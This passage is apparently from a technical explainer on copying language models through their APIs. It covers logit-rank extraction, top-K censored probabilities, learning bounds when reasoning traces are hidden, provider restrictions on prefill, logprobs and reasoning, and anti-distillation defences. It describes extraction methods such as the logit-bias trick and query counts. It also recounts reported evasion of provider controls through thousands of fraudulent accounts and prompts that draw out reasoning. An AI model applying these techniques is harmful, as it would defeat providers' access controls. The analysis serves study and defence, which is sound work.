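A copier who collects the full logits for 5,000 varied prefixes can put them in a table and find that its rank is 4,096. Factoring the table gives the output matrix, which contains about 205 million numbers, up to an unknown invertible transformation that the earlier layers could undo. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the output matrix of production models with an algebraic method of this kind, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and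 colleagues, 2026).

The three kinds of rank describe different tables and can differ greatly for the same source, such as the one that repeats 100 random bits.

| Kind of rank | What the table lists for each history | Rank when repeating 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution rank | Probabilities of whole futures | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Logit rank | Next-token logits after each possible future | 100 |
| Output-layer rank | Next-token logits right after the history | 1 |

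The output-layer rank doesn't limit how complicated the earlier layers are. A network with a vocabulary of two tokens has an output-layer rank of 1 even if it computes a pseudorandom function, which no efficient algorithm can learn. The logit rank of such a network must be very large, because otherwise the logit-query algorithm could copy it. The transformer design therefore doesn't guarantee low logit rank, although researchers have found it in the trained models they measured.

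### Interfaces that show only the top tokens

Both the output-layer method and the logit algorithm use the logits of the entire vocabulary. Nie and colleagues study interfaces that show only the K most likely tokens. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems and examined its next-token distributions at 3,200 positions. With K = 20, the hidden tokens had a total probability of 0.176 on average. Two distributions that agree on everything the interface shows can therefore differ by about that much in total variation distance. If the interface gives only relative scores for the 20 tokens, not their probabilities, this distance rises to 0.908 on average.

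These limits apply to a single answer. If an interface lets the user add a chosen amount to any token's logit, the copier can push 19 hidden tokens at a time into the visible list, alongside one reference token, then subtract the added amounts. With this model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, about 8,000 queries would reveal the full logits for one prefix.

Without such a setting, the copier has only sampled text and the top 20 probabilities. The logit algorithm then cannot compute the average log probability it needs. Liu and Moitra's theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only sources with low distribution rank, which modern language models don't have.

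## Does hiding a model's reasoning make it harder to imitate?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or a trace, before they answer. Someone trying to imitate a model has more to learn from if they see the trace as well as the answer, and noisy parities show how much difference this can make.

Suppose the source with 1,000 random bits, a secret subset S and a noise rate of 0.1 writes down the running parity of the bits in S after each position, before it gives the noisy answer. For example, with S = {1, 3} and the bits 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 0. Each parity depends on at most two earlier bits, the previous parity and the input bit at that position. The parity changes at position j exactly when the input bit is 1 and j belongs to S. A copier can therefore tell whether j is in S from any string with a 1 at position j, by checking whether the parity changed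 there. With 20 random strings, the chance that some position never has a 1 is below one in a thousand, so 20 strings are almost always enough to find S.

If the source hides the running parities, the copier again has to solve learning parity with noise (LPN). About 1,900 strings are enough in principle, but there is no known feasible method for learning from them.

The steps don't have to follow the order of the input. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) writes bits as +1 and −1 and builds the parity as a tree in which each new token is the product of two earlier ones. The parity of 16 bits takes 15 such steps, done in four rounds. The copier doesn't know which two tokens each step multiplies, but with 1,000 inputs there are only about half a million pairs to try. A wrong pair fits 40 random strings with probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

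Even without noise, gradient training has trouble when the reasoning steps are hidden. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that networks trained only on the answers, with a tiny error in each averaged gradient, need exponentially many training steps to do noticeably better than guessing. This is because, as in the statistical query bounds, the averaged gradient hardly depends on S. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the result to finite samples, but only for models that process each example separately, which excludes Gaussian elimination. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits when the training data include the reasoning steps, and a much weaker bound when they don't.

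### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap in general. It models a reasoner as a deterministic next-token rule, which reads a string and returns one token. Starting from a prompt, the reasoner repeatedly applies the rule to the string so far and appends the result. The last token after T steps is the answer. For example, if the rule returns 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise, then from the prompt 01 the reasoner writes 1, 0, 1, so its answer after three steps is 1.

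Under chain-of-thought supervision, the learner trains on the prompt, every intermediate token and the answer, while under end-to-end supervision it trains on only the prompt and the answer. In both cases, it must predict the answers to new prompts from the same distribution with an error rate of at most ε. The learner doesn't choose the training prompts.

If the class contains finitely many rules, hiding the trace need not cost many examples. A rule determines its answers, so N rules produce at most N different mappings from prompts to answers, however long the traces are. Joshi and colleagues show that

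$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples are enough under either kind of supervision. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 14,000. The learner only has to find a rule that fits all the examples, which may take far too long.

It matters that the reasoner uses the same rule at every step. In an earlier model by Malach, each step could have its own rule, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even with visible traces.

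### How many examples hiding costs

For an infinite class of rules, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of strings on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of next tokens. On a larger set of K strings, the rules can produce at most (eK/v)^v patterns.

A set of m visible traces contains mT prefixes. With v = 100, m = 10,000 and T = 1,000, the rules can continue these prefixes in at most about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ patterns. If the traces are hidden, different rules may pass through different intermediate strings, up to 2ᵀ for each prompt, and the same bound rises to about 2¹⁰⁰⁸⁰⁰ patterns. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so Joshi and colleagues obtain bounds of order v log T/ε with traces and vT/ε without them, ignoring smaller terms. For some classes the factor of T is unavoidable, because a learner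 given fewer than vT/2 answers can be wrong on at least a quarter of new prompts.

Other classes need far fewer answers. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that nearly any growth rate between constant and linear can occur under end-to-end supervision. For example, the number of answers grows as √T for one class and as log T for another. They also prove that no single number computed from a class, as the VC dimension is, can both identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound their growth rates. The number of extra answers needed when the reasoning is hidden therefore has to be worked out for each kind of rule.

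Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on T when traces are visible, but their bound contains an extra factor that can be exponential in v. Li later removed this factor with a learner that must build a very large graph for every new prompt.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same optimum for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They train several rules, each on a random resample of the traces, and choose every token by majority vote. For traces of 1,000 tokens and a failure probability δ of 0.01, 18 rules are enough. A single rule that fits the data may make rare mistakes at many steps, and these add up over a long trace. The vote is correct whenever most of the rules are correct at that step, even if different rules fail at different steps. The method needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε traces,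 the same as for learning to predict one token.

### Linear thresholds

Hiding a model's reasoning mainly increases the computation needed to imitate it. Joshi and colleagues show this with a simple rule that multiplies each of the last d bits by a fixed weight, sums the products and a constant b, and returns 1 if the total is at least 0.

Every visible token gives an inequality on the weights. If d = 2, the string ends in 11 and the next token is 0, then w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 such inequalities, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time. Without the trace, the learner knows only that some inequality holds at the last step, not which one, because the bits that enter it depend on the unknown weights.

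Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone, assuming that some circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates are hard to learn. This would follow from any of several cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of recognising quadratic residues. The proof turns a circuit into a linear-threshold rule that computes the gates one at a time. The rule uses the same weights at every step, so the prompt must contain padded copies of the input, arranged so that the right bits line up with the right weights each time. For a two-layer circuit with 100 gates and 1,000 inputs, their construction uses up to about 21 million weights.

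*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives a smaller construction for two-layer circuits. It has on the order of as many weights as the number of inputs times the number of gates, or about 100,000 in the same example. The trace has 199 tokens: the outputs of the 99 gates in the first layer, 99 zeros, and the answer. A learner who sees the trace can learn each gate separately, because each gate is a linear threshold of bits the learner can see. If the trace is hidden, the learner has to learn the whole circuit from answers alone. Under an assumption about lattice problems, this is hard even for short traces, whose length grows only slightly faster than log d × log log d.

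Learning this class also takes fewer examples with traces. There are at most 2^O(d²) linear-threshold rules on d bits, so on the order of d²/ε answers are enough. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that for T of at least d², some sets of order d² prompts can receive every possible pattern of answers, so a number of that order is also necessary. With traces, on the order of d/ε examples are enough, by the result of Hanneke and colleagues.

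This saving depends on the prompts coming from a fixed distribution. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) consider an adversary that picks the prompts one at a time. The learner guesses each answer, then sees either the correct answer alone or the full trace. For linear thresholds, the best possible learner makes on the order of d² mistakes in the worst case, whether it sees the full traces or only the answers.

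### Choosing the prompts

As shown earlier, a copier who can choose prompts can copy a noisy parity source without seeing the running parities. But hiding the steps of a computation can still stop such a copier if the function is hard to learn from chosen inputs.

Naor and Reingold built pseudorandom functions that circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates can compute, assuming that a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. Joshi and colleagues' construction lets a linear-threshold rule compute such a function gate by gate. Suppose an interface accepts any input x, encodes it as a prompt for the rule, and returns only the last bit. The copier then sees only the function's values at inputs it chooses, so no efficient copier can predict the values at new inputs. If the interface also returns the trace of intermediate bits, the copier can fit the rule's weights by linear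 programming and predict nearly all the new answers.

The source of pseudorandom values discussed earlier was hard to copy even for a copier that could choose prefixes and see next-token probabilities. The trace helps here because it breaks the function into steps that are easy to learn. If the model computed the function inside its network before writing its first token, the copier would see no such steps. Joshi and colleagues likewise assume that the next-token rule is easy to fit. They note that if it is hard to fit, there is no general reason to expect repeated applications of it to be easier to learn.

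### When the steps are random

Language models draw tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different traces and answers. Doron-Arad and colleagues therefore extend the model to rules that give a probability for each next token. They use binary tokens, run the rule for M steps, and ask the learner to estimate the probability that the last token is 1.

Let p(s) be the probability that the next token after the string s is 1. With two steps, the answer to the prompt x is 1 with probability

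$$q(x)=p(x)\,p(x1)+(1-p(x))\,p(x0).$$

If p(x) = 0.7, p(x1) = 0.9 and p(x0) = 0.2, the sum is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With M steps, the sum has one term for each of the 2^(M−1) possible hidden traces. For 1,000 steps that is about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ terms, and even the model's owner, who knows every next-token probability, may have no efficient way to add them up.

Suppose the prompt lists conditions on n bits. The model draws n random bits as its hidden trace, checks the conditions, and answers "yes" if they all hold. Generating an answer is quick, but the probability of "yes" is the number of bit settings that satisfy all the conditions, divided by 2ⁿ. An exact evaluator for the answers would therefore solve the counting problem that made OR-gate distributions hard to evaluate.

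The owner can still estimate the probability of a short answer by repeated sampling. For a long answer, the owner could draw hidden traces at random and average the probabilities they give to the answer, but a reliable average may require a huge number of traces. Suppose the model uses its hidden trace to choose one of a million topics, then writes an essay on it. Only about one trace in a million matches the topic of a given essay, and the others give the essay almost no probability, so the owner would need to draw millions of traces. In this example, the owner could save time by identifying the topic from the essay and considering only traces that choose it. In general, though, finding the traces that could have led to an answer may require inverting a one-way function.

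The copier has the same difficulty if it trains a student that reasons before it answers. To compute the student's log loss on one of the original's answers, it would have to sum the joint probability of trace and answer over every trace the student could produce. The loss is easy to compute for a student that answers immediately, but that student must reach the answer without the intermediate steps the original used.

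### A limit on the sample cost

In this random setting, visible traces also carry less information than before, because each token is one draw from an unknown distribution. Small errors in the probabilities can matter too. A model with a 0.1% chance of giving up at each of 1,000 steps gives up at some point with probability 0.632. For a copy that uses 0.11%, the probability is 0.667. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that a KL divergence of ε/M per step is enough to guarantee a divergence of at most ε in the answer, and that for some classes a learner must be about this accurate.

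With answers alone, the sample cost still has a limit. Let m_trace and m_answer be the numbers of traces and of answers needed to reach a given KL divergence with probability 2/3. Then

$$m_{\text{answer}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\Big(1+m_{\text{trace}}(\varepsilon/24)\Big).$$

The proof tries every possible set of hidden traces. If 100 traces of 1,000 tokens are enough for a learner to reach accuracy ε/24, the proof takes 100 prompts, fills in their traces in all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ways, and runs the learner on each version. One version contains the traces the model really produced, so one of the resulting copies is the one the learner would have built from them. Fresh answers are then enough to find a combination of the copies that predicts well. As with any finite list of candidates, the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, here about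 100 × 1,000. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 40 million answers. No computer could carry out this procedure, so the bound limits only how much information is lost by hiding the traces.

The factor M/ε is unavoidable for some classes. Doron-Arad and colleagues arrange prompts in a grid and give each one a secret sign, plus or minus. A trace from any prompt contains strong evidence about the signs of all the prompts in its row, while an answer contains only weak evidence about its own prompt's sign. A learner with traces can therefore study a whole row at once, but a learner who sees only answers must test each prompt separately, many times.

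The inequality compares learning from answers to accuracy ε with learning from traces to the finer accuracy ε/24. If both learners must reach exactly the same accuracy, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In the example that shows this, ignoring a large set of small details adds an error of almost exactly ε. A trace reveals one other fact about the model, and a learner that knows this fact can ignore the details and stay within ε. A learner that sees only answers will probably miss the fact, which puts its error slightly above ε unless it also learns some of the details. These examples are built around a particular ε, so we can infer little from them about how much harder hiding traces makes learning in a typical class.

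### Logistic rules

Doron-Arad and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to learn a random version of the linear-threshold rule, which computes the same weighted total z of the last d bits but emits 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For traces of length d², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner needs at most d/ε traces, whereas d²/ε answers are necessary and sufficient. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 traces or 100 million answers.

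Here, learning from traces takes fewer examples but more text. Each trace has a million tokens, so the 100,000 traces contain 10¹¹ tokens, a thousand times as many as the answers.

The bound of d/ε traces comes from an estimator that may take too long to run. For efficient learning, Doron-Arad and colleagues choose the weights that make the observed traces most likely. This is a convex problem, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, but their analysis requires on the order of d²/ε traces, again ignoring logarithmic factors. It is not known whether an efficient learner can succeed with d/ε traces.

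If the LPN assumption holds, no efficient learner can work from the answers alone. The proof uses a logistic rule that computes a noisy parity by counting. Given an input of n bits, the rule's kth token is 1 if at least k of the bits in the secret subset are 1. If three of those bits are 1, the trace starts 1, 1, 1 and continues with zeros. The final step adds these tokens with alternating signs, which gives 1 for an odd count (1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for three) and 0 for an even one. The logistic function turns this sum into a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 that the last token is 1. As with linear thresholds, the prompt has to hold many shifted copies of the input. For a 1,000-bit input, the prompt is about a billion bits long, so it is far from anything a user would type.

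A learner who sees this rule's traces can read off the number of 1s in the subset S, almost always without error. Each count gives an ordinary linear equation about which positions belong to S, and slightly more than 1,000 of these equations determine S. If the learner sees only the last token, each sample gives a noisy parity of the bits in S instead of their count.

### Correct traces from different reasoners

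A copier may collect traces from several models or several versions of one. People build training sets in a similar way. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, the MathInstruct dataset combines 13 collections with different reasoning styles, and the NuminaMath-CoT project rewrites solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums into a uniform format. The paper examines whether such work is necessary when every trace is correct and ends in the right answer.

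It proves that two reasoners can be enough to remove the computational benefit of traces, even if the learner knows which one wrote each trace. This is possible because a trace may reveal nothing beyond the answer. Suppose the question is whether a number from 0 to 9 lies between 3 and 5, inclusive. One reasoner checks whether the number is at least 3 and whether it is at most 5, so its trace is always "yes, yes" when the answer is yes. The other separately checks whether the number equals 3, 4 or 5, so its trace is always "no, no, no" when the answer is no. If the dataset takes its yes examples from the first reasoner and its no examples from the second, the learner could fill in every trace from the answer alone.

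The proof does the same with the decryption function of a cryptosystem, where the checks depend on a secret key. Both reasoners use linear-threshold rules, which are easy to learn from the traces of either reasoner alone. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient learner that sees this combination can do noticeably better than guessing.

The learner can still fit one rule to each reasoner's traces. For a new prompt, it can write two traces, one of which is very likely to be correct, but it can't identify which. If something else could check the traces, the learner could choose the correct one. It could also do this if it could predict which reasoner a prompt belongs to, so the hardness requires the split between the reasoners to be hard to learn as well.

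A second hardness result concerns traces from several reasoners, where each prompt goes to a randomly chosen reasoner and the learner doesn't know which one. If the learner could separate the traces by reasoner, it could train on one group and ignore the rest. Without that separation, the problem is hard when the number of reasoners grows slowly with d. The researchers conjecture that two reasoners are enough to make it hard.

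A learner that controls the collection can avoid both problems. In each round, it picks some prompts whose answers it knows and requests traces from a single reasoner, which can change between rounds. It fits a rule to these traces, then concentrates on prompts that its rules so far get wrong. This method, called boosting, combines the rules into an accurate predictor. The number of traces per round doesn't depend on the target error ε, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, so a more accurate copy mostly needs more answers and few extra traces.

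### Summaries and other partial traces

A model may also show a summary of its reasoning, or only some of the steps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* leaves open which classes are easy to learn from incomplete traces, but the example of parities shows that the size of the gaps can determine whether learning is easy.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that common fully connected networks need on the order of d^(k−1) gradient steps to learn a parity of k out of d bits, for k of at least 2. For d = 1,000, that is about a million steps for a three-bit parity and a thousand for a two-bit parity. Revealing one of the three bits would therefore reduce the number of steps by a factor of about a thousand.

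For the 1,000-bit noisy parity, suppose the source divides its input into ten blocks of 100 bits and outputs the parity of the secret positions in each block, each with a 10% chance of error. The copier can then solve ten separate 100-bit problems, which is easy to do by drawing batches of samples until one has only correct labels. If the source outputs only two parities, each for a block of 500 bits, the same method takes about 2⁷⁶ tries per block.

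## What do the theorems imply for copying a deployed language model?

Someone copying a commercial model works through its API, an interface that lets programs send prompts and receive replies. The theorems that apply depend on what the API returns, and at least one large provider's API returns less than it used to.

### What the interfaces expose

Any customer can submit a prompt and receive sampled text. Each request is a conditional query whose prefix must end where the model's reply begins. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once offered a feature called prefill that relaxed this limit. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide that was online in 2025, describes how a developer could write the first words of a reply and let Claude continue from there. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 return an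 error for such requests.

Losing prefill makes only some sources harder to copy. Suppose a model writes 1,000 random bits and then their noisy parity on a secret subset. With prefill, a copier can choose the bits and find the subset with the 36,000 queries counted earlier. Without it, the copier sees only bits that the model drew, and faces the LPN problem. But if the user supplies the bits and the model answers with the parity, the copier can choose the bits without prefill.

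According to OpenAI's documentation, developers can request the log probabilities of output tokens. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. Claude's compatibility layer for programs written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for log probabilities and leaves that field of the reply empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

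The same page shows that customers can no longer lower the temperature on Claude 4.7 and later models, so a copier can't remove the sampling noise that way. Another setting, top_p, stays at 0.99, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold about 99% of the probability. Even unlimited samples therefore don't reveal the rarest tokens, but a copier of the service doesn't need them because other customers never see them either.

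Reasoning text is the most restricted output. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers using these models can receive either a readable summary of the reasoning or an empty field, which is the default. The reasoning itself comes in encrypted blocks, which developers send back on later turns so that the model can keep using it. OpenAI also offers encrypted reasoning tokens.

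According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer models also reject a request if the conversation before an encrypted block has changed since the model wrote the block. The company explains that editing earlier turns is a common technique in illicit distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs without permission. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also list a refusal category for attempts to extract reasoning.

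| Output or control | Status in late 2026 | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a chosen prompt | Standard | Conditional queries whose prefix ends before the reply |
| Choosing the first words of the reply | Error on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Conditional queries with any prefix |
| Probabilities of likely tokens | OpenAI offers them, Claude's compatibility layer doesn't | Partial probability access |
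| Reasoning | Encrypted, with an optional summary from Claude | End-to-end supervision, or a partial trace |

The algorithm that copies models of low logit rank needs the probability of every possible next token after prefixes it chooses, and neither API provides these probabilities directly. In practice, copiers collect text and use it to fine-tune a model they already have.

### Text against probabilities

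The parity example suggests that probabilities should be far more useful than text for copying a model, but an experiment by Nie and colleagues on a real network found the opposite. Their teacher was the small Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems to raise its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Students started from the same base model. The researchers measured how much of the teacher's 40.6-point gain each student recovered, averaged over three training runs.

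| Training signal | Student's accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k probabilities on the questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| All probabilities on the questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 answers written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Written answers and probabilities | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The two students trained only on probabilities saw the teacher's predictions along the text of the question but never saw an answer, while the written answers contained worked solutions. The comparison therefore mostly measures what a student gains from seeing the teacher's worked solutions. A copier who requested probabilities at every token of an answer would also have the answer, and Nie and colleagues treat that as equivalent to having generated text. Since text alone recovered nearly everything, the experiment can show little about what probabilities add to text. The last row differs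 from full recovery by no more than the variation between runs.

Sharing a base model probably helped the students, so the researchers call their results something like an upper bound. In a second experiment, with a teacher fine-tuned to write code, students recovered 46.3% of the gain when trained on top-k probabilities, 44.4% when trained on all probabilities, and 100% when trained on generated text. Text was again the best signal, but hiding the less likely tokens made no clear difference.

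### What top-k probabilities leave out

As noted earlier, an API that shows the mathematics teacher's 20 most likely tokens hides an average probability of 0.176, and the copier can't tell which of the other tokens hold it. If the API returns only relative scores, even the total probability of the hidden tokens is unknown. Nie and colleagues prove that the largest possible distance between two distributions that fit the answer is then

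$$U_K=\frac{M e^{\tau}}{Z+M e^{\tau}},$$

where M is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest visible score, and Z is the sum of e raised to each visible score. The extreme case occurs when every hidden token is as likely as the last visible one. With more than 150,000 hidden tokens this allows a great deal of hidden probability, and showing 100 tokens instead of 20 lowers the average only from 0.908 to 0.809.

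A copier who knows the base model can narrow this down by assuming that fine-tuning didn't raise any hidden token's score by much. If no score rose by more than 1, the average falls to 0.492. But that assumption was false for this teacher, since the largest rise at a typical position was 4.25.

These figures describe single positions, and a student learns from many at once. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined what happens when a student trains on truncated probabilities. They had full access to their teacher models, so their experiments concern the training signal and aren't attacks on an API.

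The usual recipe keeps the teacher's k most likely tokens, rescales the teacher's and the student's probabilities for those tokens so that each set adds up to 1, and minimizes the KL divergence between the two. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that this loss depends only on the ratios between the retained tokens' probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the retained tokens a total probability of 0.8, and the student has the right ratios but a total of 0.4. The training loss is zero, although the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary is at least 0.335 nats. The gradient therefore does not move the student's total toward the teacher's.

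They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one, with k = 256. Before training, the probability that the student gave to tokens outside the retained set differed from the teacher's by 0.028 on average. Training on truncated probabilities increased the difference to 0.057, while training on full probabilities reduced it slightly, to 0.026. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on real text, as most recipes do, cut the difference between the two students' totals to about a quarter but did not eliminate it.

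This drift comes from the rescaling. An API that returns true probabilities also reveals the total probability of the hidden tokens, so a copier could treat "any other token" as one more outcome and train on it. The copier still wouldn't know how that total is divided among the hidden tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed on seven models that one position's retained probabilities determine the whole distribution only when k, the number of retained tokens, is at least d + 1, where d is the size of the network's final hidden state. This holds even if the copier knows the output matrix. For d = 4,096, the copier would need 4,097 tokens, and commercial APIs show about 20.

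The effect of keeping the teacher's probabilities for only k tokens depended on the training text. On existing text, the student trained with k = 256 had a log loss about 0.04 nats per token higher than the one trained on full probabilities, and the choice of teacher and student mattered more than k did. When a student trained on text it had written itself, keeping only 100 tokens raised the KL divergence from 0.59 to 4.03 nats on the half of positions where the teacher was more uncertain, and from 0.42 to 0.45 on the other half.

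Earlier studies disagree about whether truncation hurts. Khanbayov and Kurban cite several that found it harmless or helpful, and one that measured a penalty of 0.11 nats at k = 128. They predicted that truncation would help when the teacher ranks its rare tokens unreliably, but their experiment contradicted this. In all three settings they tried, the student kept getting closer to the teacher as k rose to 4,096.

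### Copying from text in practice

Providers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The best-known account of unauthorized copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that three Chinese laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations.

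Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from other companies. It didn't publish data that an outsider could check. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it already supported restricting chip exports and argues in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. It claims that rival models depend "in significant part" on extracted abilities but gives no measurement of what any of them gained.

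If the account is right, the copiers weren't trying to reproduce Claude's distribution. Anthropic says they concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning in which the model acts over many steps. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. Others had it write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model worked steps even though the original reasoning is hidden. The copiers also used far fewer queries than the copying theorems require. The worst-case bound for the logit algorithm was about 5 × 10⁴² queries for texts of 100 tokens.

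A later accusation that a rival had distilled Claude Fable 5 met with more doubt. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which was too little time to collect data, train a model and release it.

Providers can also try to prove copying afterwards. According to Anthropic's release notes for November 2026, text from several Claude models carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that a detector can recognize. Other researchers have found that a student model trained on watermarked text retains a detectable trace, even when that text is a small part of its training data. A watermark might therefore support a legal claim, but it doesn't stop anyone from training on the text.

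### Reducing the number of independent samples

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence that makes collected text less informative without changing what any single customer receives. A language model turns a prompt and a list of random numbers into a reply, and a provider normally draws new random numbers for each request. Under their scheme, the random numbers instead depend on the prompt's topic group and how many prompts the account has already sent in that group.

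If two accounts each ask for a proof of the same theorem as their third question in that group, both requests use the same random numbers, so identical prompts get identical replies. Within one account, the counter goes up with every request, so the random numbers never repeat. As long as the random number generator is secure, each customer therefore gets independent replies with the model's usual probabilities. Only someone who combines several accounts can notice the identical replies.

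In the simplest version there are no prompts, and K accounts make T requests each. The copier pays for KT samples and receives only T different ones. Diao and colleagues compare the student's average loss on the collected data, L̂, with its expected loss on the true distribution, L. With probability at least 1 − δ, every student in the class satisfies

$$|\hat L-L|\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak{R}_T+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

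Here B is the largest possible loss, and 𝔑_T (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well the class can fit random noise on T samples. It typically shrinks as 1/√T. With ordinary sampling, KT replaces T throughout. With K = 50 accounts, the defence therefore makes the bound about √50 ≈ 7 times larger. With 20,000 requests per account, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, it raises the second term from 0.0015 to 0.011.

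When customers send prompts, the number N of topic groups that the copier's prompts fall into partly takes the place of K. There are at most NT different sets of random numbers, so NT replaces T in the formula. The bound also has two more error terms, one for the variety of prompts within a group and one for uneven coverage of the groups. The defence has its full effect only if N is much smaller than K.

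By Anthropic's figures, the copier made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account if spread evenly. If the accounts had fallen into 1,000 topic groups, the copier would have had at most 667,000 sets of random numbers, and the main error terms would have been about five times larger than with ordinary sampling. With 24,000 groups or more, the bound wouldn't predict any loss.

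These are upper bounds on the student's error, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. Diao and colleagues argue that bounds of this form are usually tight up to constants. For prompts, their proof also assumes that a small change in the prompt changes the reply only slightly when the random numbers are fixed. This is doubtful for text, where one different token can change everything after it.

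In a test of the scheme, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters rephrased each training question nine times and answered all ten versions. Under the defence, versions in the same topic group shared random numbers only 70% of the time, to imitate errors in the grouping. Smaller models then trained on the answers.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
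| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence lowered every student's score, but the students kept 56% to 81% of their gains. (The paper's prose gives smaller gains on GSM8K than these accuracies imply.) The middle columns also show that text from a much larger teacher can improve a student considerably. Some of that improvement may come from learning the expected answer format, since the researchers tested the students without worked examples.

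Diao and colleagues trained a student image model on a million images collected through 50 accounts. They scored it with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Sharing all of the random numbers raised the score from 8.5 to 29.8. The student's training loss fell while its loss on new images more than doubled, a sign that it had memorized its data. When 70% of the random numbers were shared and 70% of the requests went to the right group, the score rose only to 9.2.

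Diao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against a copier working out the grouping and avoiding the overlap. Researchers who query a model honestly from many accounts would also get less varied replies. When the model's reply is nearly the same every time, sharing random numbers doesn't reduce the information in the replies.

The defence restricts a copier's access to samples, while the hardness theorems concern the computation needed to learn from them. A copier with a single account can still collect independent samples, but more slowly. For noisy parities, computation is the obstacle even when the copier has plenty of samples. Making samples scarce helps a provider whose model is easy to learn, since the hardness theorems don't protect such a model.

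### From the hardest case to a particular model

The theorems imply that if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient program, even one that can choose prompts and see output probabilities, can closely copy every efficient language model through its API. Every such program fails on some network that computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key.

The argument depends on a secret, such as the hidden subset in the hard parity, the signing key in the signature-based Ising model, or the two primes in the hidden coin. Ordinary text need not contain anything like this, and there is some reason to doubt that training on text would plant such a secret by accident. A model's abilities are ones that gradient training was able to find from the data it had. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, gradient training failed to find a parity over 49 bits when given only the finished strings.

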